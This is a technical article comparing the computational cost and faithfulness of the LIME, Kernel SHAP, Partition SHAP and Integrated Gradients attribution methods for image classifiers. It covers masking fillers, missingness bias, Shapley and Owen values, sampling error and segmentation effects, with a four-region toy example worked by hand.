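# Computational cost and faithfulness of image attribution methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients

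## Image attribution, masking and the Shapley value

An image attribution method produces an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region of an image a number for how far it raised or lowered a classifier's score for one class. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients are four widely used methods. The first three run the classifier on many partly hidden copies of the image and compare the outputs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel. All four have some connection to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain among the players who produced it. They differ in how much computation they need and in faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on.

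### Classifier outputs and attribution maps

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number, a logit, for each class it can recognise. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically returns 1,000 logits. An attribution method explains one class at a time, and the number it explains, called the target score, is either the logit or the probability of that class.

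Attribution maps for a class's logit and its probability can differ. Softmax divides the exponential of one logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so a region can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the dog logit, by lowering the logit of "cat". That region gets positive credit in a map of the dog probability but none in a map of the dog logit.

People want such maps because a correct label can rest on the wrong evidence. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) lists known cases: a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, animal classifiers that relied on water, and models that picked up source tags printed on the photographs. Test accuracy does not expose such a shortcut if the test photographs contain the same snow or tags, but a map that credits the background might.

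An attribution map might also mislead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) presents Integrated Gradients maps for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, that highlight the green background behind a goldfinch but not the black parts of a killer whale. The background may really have influenced the network, but the black parts are not highlighted because of how the method represents a missing pixel.

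### Masking, the baseline and v(S)

The obvious way to measure what a region contributes is to remove it and see how the target score changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods built on this idea and describes each by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarizes the results into an explanation.

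Removing part of an image is harder than removing a word from a sentence, because a convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid and needs a value at every position. Attribution tools therefore use masking, which replaces the hidden part of the image with a filler such as black, grey, noise, a blurred copy of the original or content painted in from the surroundings. They hide or show each region as a whole. A region may be a single pixel, a rectangle or a superpixel, which is a connected patch of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm.

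Suppose the image has M regions, and let N be the set of all of them. A coalition S is any subset of N. Its regions stay visible while filler covers the rest, and the value function v(S) is the target score of the resulting masked image. Thus v(N) is the score of the original image, and v(∅) is the score of the baseline, the image that represents "no information" and here consists entirely of filler. The target class stays fixed even when the classifier would give the masked image another label. Each new coalition requires one model evaluation, meaning one forward pass of the classifier on one image.

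The filler is part of every masked image, so it is part of v. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different fillers are therefore computing attributions for different functions. The widely used software library SHAP lets the user choose the filler. Its *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* offers two kinds of inpainting and a blur of adjustable width.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph and ran the result through ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The network predicted crossword puzzle (which a grid of black squares resembles), jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, whether the hidden patches were the most relevant, the least relevant or chosen at random. Over many images, hiding a quarter of the patches left most predictions with little to do with the picture, and hiding half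 pushed predictions towards a few unrelated classes such as maze and carton. The filler colour also affected LIME maps of ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues compared eight colours, the top-ranked regions under any two agreed hardly more than random selections would.

This distortion is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Covering irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. A masking method would therefore count those irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour.

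Softer fillers do not solve the problem. Filling with the average colour adds grey blots whose borders can act as new edges, according to *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021). In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue that a filler should remove information while keeping the image reasonably close to what the network met in training. None of the existing fillers they tested met both requirements, and inpainting did not resolve the conflict either. They also fed the network images made only of filler, which should produce nearly equal logits for all classes, but for most fillers the network predicted some class with confidence. Judging by the network's outputs, the baseline these methods measure from is therefore not neutral.

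### The Shapley value

Once v is fixed, an attribution method must turn its many values into one number per region. Removing one region at a time from the full image takes little compute, but it fails to credit regions that can stand in for one another. If either of two dog ears is enough for the label, removing one ear changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, takes every combination of regions into account. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

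For an image, the regions are the players and the target score is the gain. Start from the baseline, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and note how much the score changes at the moment region i appears. The average of that change over all M! orders is the Shapley value of region i. Many orders share the same set of earlier regions, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of  ( |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

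Here |S| is the number of regions in S, and the last factor is the marginal contribution of region i to coalition S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all M regions. There are |S|! ways to order the regions before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after it, out of M! possible orderings.

Four axioms single this formula out:

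- Efficiency: the values of all regions add up to v(N) − v(∅). In work on attribution this property usually goes by the name of completeness.
- Symmetry: two regions that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal values.
- Dummy: a region that never changes v, whatever else is visible, receives zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, each region's value is the same weighted sum of its two separate values.

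Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the theorem for games in which v(∅) = 0 and explain why no other rule satisfies all four axioms. A fully masked image rarely has a score of exactly zero, so for images one first subtracts v(∅) from every value of v. The subtracted constant cancels in the marginal contributions, so the formula stays the same.

The theorem holds for a given v but does not determine which v to use. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives a Shapley value of 1/2. Against a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input differs from the baseline, so it receives the full value of 1. Both attributions satisfy the axioms. Similarly, in the killer whale example, black filler over a black region changes no pixels. The region's marginal contribution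 is therefore zero in every coalition, and the dummy axiom requires its Shapley value to be zero, however much the network depends on the region.

One way to avoid a fixed filler is to define v(S) as the average output over all inputs that agree with the visible part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values this way because most models cannot accept inputs with gaps. Exact SHAP values are hard to compute, so they also proposed approximations. A drawback of this definition is that it can give credit to an input the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed this with a model that takes x and y but computes only y². In their data, x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, so seeing x = 5 reveals y, and the two inputs share the credit of 22.5 equally. With a baseline, x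 would get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that having so many versions of the Shapley value makes the uniqueness theorem much less meaningful.

There are also objections to the averaging. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that some of the axioms suit images poorly and need restating. Nagarajan and colleagues study features that lower the target score of the complete image but may raise it when little else is visible. In one experiment, they added a red marker to every dog photograph and some of the cat photographs. On a marked cat, the marker counts as evidence for a dog, but the Shapley value averages its effect on the whole image with its effects on fragments. The Shapley value often gave such features more credit than the least core did. The least core is a division rule from game theory that limits how far the total credit for any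 group of features may fall below the score that group gets alone.

### A toy case with four regions

Take an image with four regions, A, B, C and D. Let v(S) = 1 when A, B and C are all visible, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. For example, A, B and C could be the two eyes and the mouth, all of which a classifier needs to detect a face, and D could be the wall behind it. Of the 16 coalitions, only {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D} have the value 1.

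Whatever the order in which the regions are revealed, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of A, B and C appears, and that region is credited with the whole gain. Each of A, B and C is the last of the three to appear in a third of the orders, and revealing D never changes the score, so the Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

The formula gives the same result. Region A's marginal contribution is 1 for S = {B, C} and S = {B, C, D}, and 0 for the other six coalitions without A. The weights for those two coalitions are 2!·1!/4! = 1/12 and 3!·0!/4! = 1/4, so A's Shapley value is 1/3. Removing each region on its own from the full image would instead give A, B and C a score of 1 each, which adds up to three times the total to be shared. Adding each region on its own to the baseline would give all three a score of 0.

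The toy case also shows why exact values require so much computation. Every coalition has a positive weight in the formula, so none can be left out without further knowledge of v. If someone evaluated 15 of the 16 coalitions and skipped {A, B, C}, the results would fit both the toy classifier and one that needs all four regions, for which each Shapley value is 1/4. With M regions there are 2^M coalitions and, in general, 2^M model evaluations. At an assumed speed of 1,000 images per second, 20 regions take about 17 minutes, 30 take about twelve days and 50 take about 36,000 years. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, so computing exact values for single pixels is infeasible.

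### Four methods and four kinds of network

The four methods avoid this computation in different ways. LIME evaluates a random sample of coalitions of superpixels and fits a linear model to the scores. It weights the sample by a rule of thumb, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but with weights that would return the exact Shapley values if it used every coalition. Partition SHAP splits the image into a tree of nested rectangles and divides the credit from the top down, which yields Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players grouped in advance. Integrated Gradients moves the whole image in small steps from a baseline to the original and adds up the gradients along the way, so it hides no regions but needs access to the network's internals.

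Comparisons of these methods mostly use a few families of classifier. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, so a gradient has to pass back through every layer to reach the pixels. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which gives the gradient shortcuts. DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, so the final score draws more directly on fine detail from early layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another through attention, which does not require a complete grid of patches.

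A vision transformer therefore needs no filler if the tool can alter the forward pass and drop the hidden patches. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were dropped this way, while ResNet-50's prediction soon changed as patches were blacked out. Retraining the ResNet on images with half of the patches missing narrowed the gap, but any map then explains the retrained network, not the original. The transformer's advantage depends on dropping the patches. The network whose prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" was also a vision transformer, but it received black patches, as it would from any tool that sends the classifier ordinary masked images.

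## LIME and Kernel SHAP: fitting a linear model to masked images

LIME and Kernel SHAP approximate the value function v, with its 2^M values, by a linear model that has one coefficient per region:

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ over all regions i in S

LIME and Kernel SHAP both choose the coefficients that bring g(S) closest to v(S) on a sample of coalitions, and report the φᵢ as the attribution map. They differ in which coalitions they sample, how they weight each one in the fit, and whether g must match v exactly for the baseline and the original image. These choices determine whether the coefficients are Shapley values.

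### How LIME explains an image

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). It looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g),  with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here x is the original image, z is a masked copy of it, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible in z. The target score f(z) is the class probability. The weight π is larger for copies closer to the original. D measures that distance, using the L2 (straight-line) distance for images, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues did by allowing at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K superpixels is intractable, so they first selected K with the lasso, a regression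 that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted those K by ordinary least squares. In their example with the Inception network, K was 10.

The software package lime works a little differently. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out its default procedure:

1. The quickshift algorithm cuts the image into superpixels. It treats each pixel as a point with three colour and two position coordinates and groups the points around dense spots. Photographs from the ImageNet challenge gave about 60 superpixels on average.
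2. For each of n samples, the package flips a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays visible.
3. It fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour.
4. The classifier evaluates the n masked images.
5. Each sample gets the weight exp(−d²/(2 · 0.25²)), where d is the cosine distance between its on/off vector and the vector of all ones. If a share t of the superpixels is hidden, d = 1 − √(1 − t).
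6. A ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, fits the linear model to the weighted samples.
7. The user sees the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The weight in step 5 depends only on how many superpixels are hidden, not on which ones or on how much the pixels changed. A sample with half of its superpixels hidden gets about half the weight of the original image.

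The word "local" in LIME's name can therefore mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues drew the number of visible superpixels uniformly, so their samples included some nearly complete images. The package instead flips a coin for each superpixel, which almost never produces such an image. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of samples show between 40 and 60 of them, and the chance of showing 80 or more is below one in a billion. Within that 96%, the weights range only from about 0.34 to 0.67, so the package fits its linear model mostly to half-hidden images. A typical sample is as heavily masked as the half-blacked-out photographs that misled ResNet-50 in tests by Jain and colleagues, although lime's default filler is not black.

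### How Kernel SHAP changes the fit

Lundberg and Lee kept the linear model and the squared error, dropped the penalty Ω, and gave a coalition of size s the weight

w(s) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, s) · s · (M − s) )

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the baseline (s = 0) and the original image (s = M) the denominator is zero and the weight infinite. An infinite weight means that the fit must be exact at that point, so the two ends turn into constraints: φ₀ = v(∅), and the coefficients of all regions add up to v(N) − v(∅). The second constraint is completeness. Software can use the constraints to eliminate two unknowns, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, or put a large number such as a million in place of infinity, an option that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes.

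In practice, Kernel SHAP evaluates the baseline and the original image, then draws further coalitions with probability proportional to w, evaluates them, and solves the constrained least-squares problem. Since the sampling already accounts for the weights, every drawn coalition counts equally in the fit. The probability of drawing size s is proportional to 1/(s · (M − s)), which favours nearly empty and nearly complete images. With 50 regions, about 23% of the draws show exactly one region or hide exactly one. Every evaluation helps to estimate all M coefficients at once, whereas sampling the Shapley formula region by region requires separate evaluations for each.

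Comparing two regions i and j shows why this weight produces Shapley values. For any coalition T that contains neither region, one masked image shows T and i, and another shows T and j. Their scores differ by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}), while the linear model's predictions for them differ by φᵢ − φⱼ. At the best fit, the weighted errors in these differences must sum to zero over all such T, since otherwise moving a little credit from one region to the other would improve the fit. So φᵢ − φⱼ is the weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all such T, with weights w(|T| + 1).

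The Shapley formula leads to an average of the same kind. Subtracting the formula for j from the formula for i leaves the same score differences, each with the weight (s − 1)! · (M − s − 1)! / (M − 1)!, where s = |T| + 1. This matches w(s) = (M − 1) · (s − 1)! · (M − s − 1)! / M! up to a constant factor. The difference between any two coefficients therefore equals the difference between the corresponding Shapley values. The completeness constraint also gives the coefficients the same total as the Shapley values, so the two sets are identical. This result predates its use in machine learning, and *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) traces it to 1988 work by Charnes and colleagues.

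### The toy case under both methods

The toy classifier from the previous section takes an image with four regions and returns 1 only when A, B and C (two eyes and a mouth) are all visible; D is the wall. For M = 4, the Kernel SHAP weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of size 1, 2 and 3. The coefficient of A exceeds that of D by the weighted average change in score from replacing D with A in a coalition. The score changes, from 0 to 1, only when B and C are the other visible regions. Those coalitions have size 3, so this case has weight 1/4 out of a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the difference is 1/3. Since A, B and C are interchangeable and the four coefficients must add up to 1, the coefficients are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

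If LIME's linear model is fitted to all 16 coalitions with equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. Two of the eight coalitions that contain A have a score of 1, and none of the eight without A does, so A's coefficient is 1/4, as are B's and C's. D's is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The intercept φ₀ is −1/4, so the fitted model predicts 1/2 for the original image, whose score is 1, and −1/4 for the baseline, whose score is 0. The fit doesn't have to match either score exactly, because each image is only one of the 16 data points.

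Constraints alone would not fix this, because forcing the equally weighted fit through both end points brings the total to 1 but gives the wall 1/16. LIME's own distance weights do not fix it either. Garreau and Mardaoui derived an exact formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches with unlimited samples. For four regions at the default kernel width, the formula gives a total well above 1 and a little credit for the wall.

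| Fit to all 16 coalitions | A, B and C, each | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no constraints | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| LIME's default distance weights, no penalty | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Equal weights, both end constraints | 5/16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

With dozens of superpixels, the distance weights matter less because almost all samples are about equally far from the original image. If a classifier detects a shape only when all p superpixels it covers are unmasked, LIME gives each of them a coefficient of roughly 1/2^(p−1), whereas the Shapley value of each is 1/p. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the LIME result by running the package on handwritten digits.

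The two formulas can rank regions differently. Suppose a score is 0.9 times a detector that outputs 1 only when five regions are all visible, plus 0.1 times a detector that outputs 1 only when one other region is visible. Both methods are linear in the classifier, so their results for the two detectors add up. The Shapley value is 0.18 for each of the five regions and 0.1 for the single region. An equally weighted LIME fit ranks the single region first, giving it 0.1 and each of the five about 0.056, because images with about half their regions hidden rarely show all five together. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel distribute non-linear effects very differently.

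Which ranking is better depends on what the reader wants to measure. LIME's coefficients roughly measure a region's average effect when every other region has an even chance of being hidden. The Shapley value averages the region's effect over every stage of revealing the image, giving each stage equal weight, including the last steps before the image is complete.

### Sampling error

The toy fits used every coalition. With 60 superpixels, a tool can evaluate only a tiny fraction of them, so the coefficients depend on which ones it samples. The classifier adds no randomness, because the same masked image always gets the same score. If v were linear in the regions, M + 1 suitably varied coalitions would recover the coefficients exactly. Error arises because regions interact in ways the linear model cannot fit. This leaves residuals that differ between samples of coalitions, so the fitted coefficients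 differ too. Musco and Witter constructed value functions with increasingly large non-linear parts, and the error in the estimated Shapley values grew for every regression method they tried.

For an equally weighted fit to coin-flip samples, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2r/√n, where r is the root mean square of the residuals, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the toy case r is 1/4. With 100 samples, the coefficients of an eye and the wall therefore scatter around 0.25 and 0 respectively, each with a standard error of 0.05. Two runs typically differ by about 0.07 in any one coefficient, which is enough to swap the ranks of two superpixels of similar importance. Since lime usually highlights only the top five, such a swap can visibly change the picture.

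As far as anyone has measured, the variance of Kernel SHAP's estimates also falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proves this for a modified, unbiased version of the method. Covert and Lee could not prove it for the original, but in their experiments the variance multiplied by n stayed constant. The original was the better choice in practice because its bias was negligible and, on each of four datasets, it needed less than a twentieth as many samples as the unbiased version.

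The 1/√n rule holds only when there are far more samples than regions. When n is only slightly larger than M, some superpixels hardly vary independently of the others in the sample, so the fit can give one a large positive coefficient and another a large negative one while barely increasing the squared error. For randomly drawn inputs, the variance of the coefficients is roughly proportional to 1/(n − M) rather than 1/n, so it rises sharply as n approaches M. When n is smaller than M, infinitely many linear models fit the sample perfectly. A penalty such as ridge still gives a single answer, but that answer depends heavily on the penalty.

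LIME can also miss features that the model recognizes only when many superpixels are visible together. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, so ten particular superpixels appear together in about one of every 1,024 samples, and about 38% of runs with 1,000 samples would include no such image. Kernel SHAP is less likely to have this problem because it draws many nearly complete images.

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get low weights. That argument is weak for images with many superpixels, because choosing which superpixels to mask by coin flip leaves nearly all samples at a similar distance from the original image. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the sample size that guarantees this rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and contains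 a factor that exceeds 10^27 at the default kernel width. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

The default number of samples varies widely between software libraries. The lime package draws 1,000. Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library uses 2,048 plus two per superpixel, which makes 2,168 for 60 superpixels. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, uses 25 for both LIME and Kernel SHAP. For 60 superpixels, lime's default is about 17 samples per superpixel and the SHAP library's is about 36, while Captum's default gives fewer samples than unknowns. If a benchmark specifies only that Kernel SHAP was run "with default settings", the number of samples could therefore differ by a factor of more than 80 depending on the library, and a poor score with 25 samples may reflect sampling noise more than the method.

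### Getting more from each evaluation

The simplest remedy is paired sampling. Whenever the tool draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the image with its visible and hidden regions swapped. Covert and Lee found that, to reach the same error, Kernel SHAP without pairing needed 12.7 times as many samples on census data, 7.4 on bank marketing data, 13.7 on credit data and 2.5 on gene expression data, or about 9 on average. They could partly explain the benefit for the unbiased version of the method, and *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing also helps the original Kernel SHAP.

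Pairing reduces sampling error by cancelling some of the interactions between regions. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when both eyes are visible and 0 otherwise. This score is not linear in the two eyes, because neither eye raises it alone. But the score of an image minus the score of its complement is 1 if both eyes are visible, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is, which is linear. The interaction cancels, so it adds no sampling error. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved the general rule in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function v splits into an odd part, ½(v(S) − v(complement of S)), and an even part, ½(v(S) + v(complement of S)). The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and pairing keeps the even part from affecting the estimate. If regions interact only two at a time, Kernel SHAP with pairing recovers the Shapley values exactly. Interactions among three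 or more regions still leave some error.

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP changes how coalitions are drawn. In regression, the leverage score of a data point measures how strongly that point can influence the fit. Musco and Witter showed that a coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(M, s), so drawing by leverage means picking a size uniformly from 1 to M − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. With 50 regions, only about 4% of the draws show or hide a single region, compared with 23% for Kernel SHAP. The fit then reweights the samples so that it still estimates the Shapley values. Leverage SHAP also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

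On eight tabular datasets, with budgets from 5 to 160 evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library. The reduction was sometimes more than 90% on the small datasets, but between 25% and 51% on the four largest, which are closer to an image with dozens of superpixels. Pairing contributed more than the new draw. On Communities, one of the largest datasets, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.026 with pairing added, 0.023 for the SHAP library's version (which also pairs) and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP.

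Leverage SHAP is also guaranteed to produce a fit nearly as good as the one that uses all coalitions, with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than M. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that evaluation budgets growing like M · log⁴ M for Kernel SHAP and M · log² M for Leverage SHAP are sufficient for accurate estimates. Both results leave out constant factors, so we can't use them to calculate how many evaluations an image with 60 regions needs.

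A user can instead sample until the largest standard error among the estimates falls below a small share, for example 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, as Covert and Lee propose. Since the variance falls like 1/n, the user can also predict from an early estimate of it how many samples this will take. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) estimates the variance differently, using the fact that the number of coalitions is finite. The method's accuracy is similar to that of an existing improved Kernel SHAP.

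Newer estimators replace the linear model with a richer one. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on the odd part, uses boosted decision trees to find important interactions and then fits a polynomial containing only odd terms. It had the best average rank over eight test problems at about 100 evaluations per feature. One of the eight was a vision transformer with 16 regions and a limit of 1,705 evaluations. On that problem, the mean squared error was 12 × 10⁻⁵ for averaging over random orderings of the regions, 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for Leverage SHAP, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for OddSHAP and 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for RegressionMSR, which corrects a decision-tree model with the evaluated samples. A fast classifier can still evaluate all 65,536 coalitions of 16 regions, so this result is limited evidence of how the methods would perform with 60 superpixels.

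ShapleyOG (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores so far to choose each new pair of coalitions. It keeps a statistical model of v and evaluates the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of the idea could take hours or days of computation on top of the model evaluations, and ShapleyOG cut that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. Rundel and colleagues found that it beats methods with a fixed draw, at equal total time, when a single evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. An image classifier that handles 1,000 images per second is a hundred times faster than that, so the time is probably better spent on evaluating more masked images.

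All these remedies bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley value of a given v. They do not affect the choice of filler or regions, and most of the evidence for them comes from tabular data rather than images.

### What the segmentation decides

Both methods fit their regression to lists of ones and zeros, not to the image itself, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains for LIME on scanned documents. The segmentation algorithm therefore determines what the coefficients can express before the classifier runs. Quickshift, the default in the lime package, uses only colour and position to draw the region borders. Kernel SHAP also needs regions, so the borders limit it in the same way.

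The way the image is divided into segments determines how many coefficients the fit must estimate, and therefore how many masked images the model must evaluate. Splitting the wall in the toy example into ten pieces would leave the Shapley values of the eyes and mouth unchanged, because the pieces never affect the score, but the fit would have to estimate 13 coefficients instead of four.

The placement of superpixel borders also changes how credit is divided. If a segmentation merges the two eyes into one region, the toy case has two regions that matter, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. The eyes together now receive 1/2 instead of the 2/3 they received as separate regions, even though the classifier and photograph are the same. Splitting a feature affects LIME more strongly, because its coefficients halve for every additional superpixel the feature touches. If a shape lies inside one superpixel,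 that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1, but if the shape's edge crosses into a neighbour, both superpixels get about 1/2. Garreau and Mardaoui note that this happens even when only a very small part of the shape lies across the border. A superpixel that is almost entirely background can therefore get as much credit as the one that contains nearly all of the object.

Each superpixel gets a single attribution, so opposite effects inside it cancel. If one half of a superpixel raises the target score and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the superpixel may get an attribution of zero, and running the model on more masked images won't separate the two effects.

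The segmentation also affects how well the filler hides a superpixel. Quickshift groups pixels of similar colour, and lime hides a superpixel by filling it with its own mean colour, so a patch of even blue sky looks almost the same hidden as visible. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that for a linear classifier, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's weight times the difference between the pixel and its filler. If the weights are equal across the superpixel, the coefficient is zero however large they are, because the differences from the mean add up to zero. More generally, lime would produce an attribution map of zeros for a classifier that relied only on the average colour of each superpixel. A fixed filler colour avoids this problem but brings back the one from the killer whale example.

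Hiding or showing superpixels cannot isolate evidence that covers the whole image, whichever algorithm draws them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". When the evidence is in a particular region, the choice of segmentation algorithm matters, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) studied this choice using biological images. If a comparison of LIME and Kernel SHAP uses a different segmentation for each, it therefore partly measures the effect of segmentation.

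## Partition SHAP: dividing credit down a tree of rectangles

Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP needs no segmentation. It starts with the whole image and progressively cuts it into smaller rectangles, using most of its model evaluations where the score changes most. It is the SHAP library's default method for images, as SHAP's *image plot* shows. To reduce computation, it ignores most coalitions, which changes the attributions it is estimating.

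### Halving the image and the credit

The SHAP library's image masker arranges the pixels in a tree of axis-aligned splits. The root is the whole image. The masker cuts each rectangle in half across its longer side to make two children, and continues down to single pixels. A 224 by 224 image gives two halves of 112 by 224, then four squares of 112 by 112.

Suppose a rectangle T has halves T₁ and T₂, and a set Q of pixels outside T is already visible. Revealing T changes the score by v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q). To divide this change, the explainer evaluates two new images, one that shows Q and T₁ and one that shows Q and T₂. The share of T₁ is the average of its effect with T₂ hidden and its effect with T₂ visible, and the share of T₂ is calculated the same way. These shares are the Shapley values of a two-player game. They add up to the change being divided, so completeness holds after every split.

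Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, wrote the whole procedure as a recursive formula, which they had not found in earlier publications. For a pixel i inside T₁, it is

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)  if T has halves T₁ and T₂

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ( v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ) / |T|  if T stays whole

where |T| is the number of pixels in T. The attribution of pixel i is Ωᵢ(∅, N). This is the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977.

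The Shapley value averages over all orders of revealing the regions, while the Owen value averages only over those in which each rectangle's regions are revealed consecutively. With four regions grouped into two pairs, 8 of the 24 orders qualify.

### The toy case: the same classifier, different credit

Suppose the first cut through the toy image separates the eyes, {A, B}, from the mouth and the wall, {C, D}.

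In half of the permitted orders, the eyes come first. The mouth then completes the face, whether it appears before or after the wall, and receives the whole gain of 1. In the other half, the mouth and the wall come first, and A and B complete the face equally often. The Owen values are therefore (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0), whereas the Shapley values are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The formula also gives 1/2 for C, whose marginal contributions to ∅, {D}, {A, B} and {A, B, D} are 0, 0, 1 and 1, each with weight 1/4.

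The calculation uses 12 of the 16 coalitions. It skips {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}, which each contain one region from each half. In a larger tree, it uses a coalition only if at most one rectangle at each level is partly visible.

The shift towards the mouth comes from the grouping, since the image, the filler and the classifier are the same as before. Evaluating the skipped coalitions would not change the result, because the formula gives them no weight. With the pairs {A, C} and {B, D}, eye B would get 1/2, and averaging over the three possible pairings gives the Shapley values again. In a photograph, the position of the midline determines the pairing, so cropping the picture differently could change which part of a face gets the most credit.

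More evaluations therefore bring Partition SHAP closer to the Owen values of its own tree, which generally differ from the Shapley values. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the library's exact, permutation and partition explainers all give the same answer with unlimited evaluations, but this holds only if all three respect the same tree. For a linear model, a region's effect is the same whatever else is visible, so the choice of orders makes no difference and, according to SHAP, the Owen values equal the Shapley values.

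The documentation presents the grouping as an advantage because each group gets the credit it would get as a single feature, regardless of how the model's output changes when only part of the group is present. This makes sense for strongly correlated features, because real data may never contain one without the others. But half of a photograph is seldom a group of strongly correlated features. For example, a vertical cut through a dog on a lawn groups its head with part of the lawn and its tail with the rest.

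### What a complete tree costs

At depth k, a balanced tree has 2^k rectangles. Each appears in 2^k contexts, because at every cut on the way down from the root the other half may be hidden or visible. Splitting every rectangle in every context takes two evaluations each time, or 2 · 4^k for that level. Rashid and colleagues express the total for a tree of depth d as a recurrence:

a(d) = 4 · a(d − 1) + 2,  with a(0) = 0

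The recurrence has the solution a(d) = ⅔ · (4^d − 1). (The formula printed in *ShapBPT* has d − 1 as the exponent, which does not fit the recurrence but gives the same rate of growth.) In the toy case, d = 2, so there are 10 evaluations, or 12 with the baseline and the original image.

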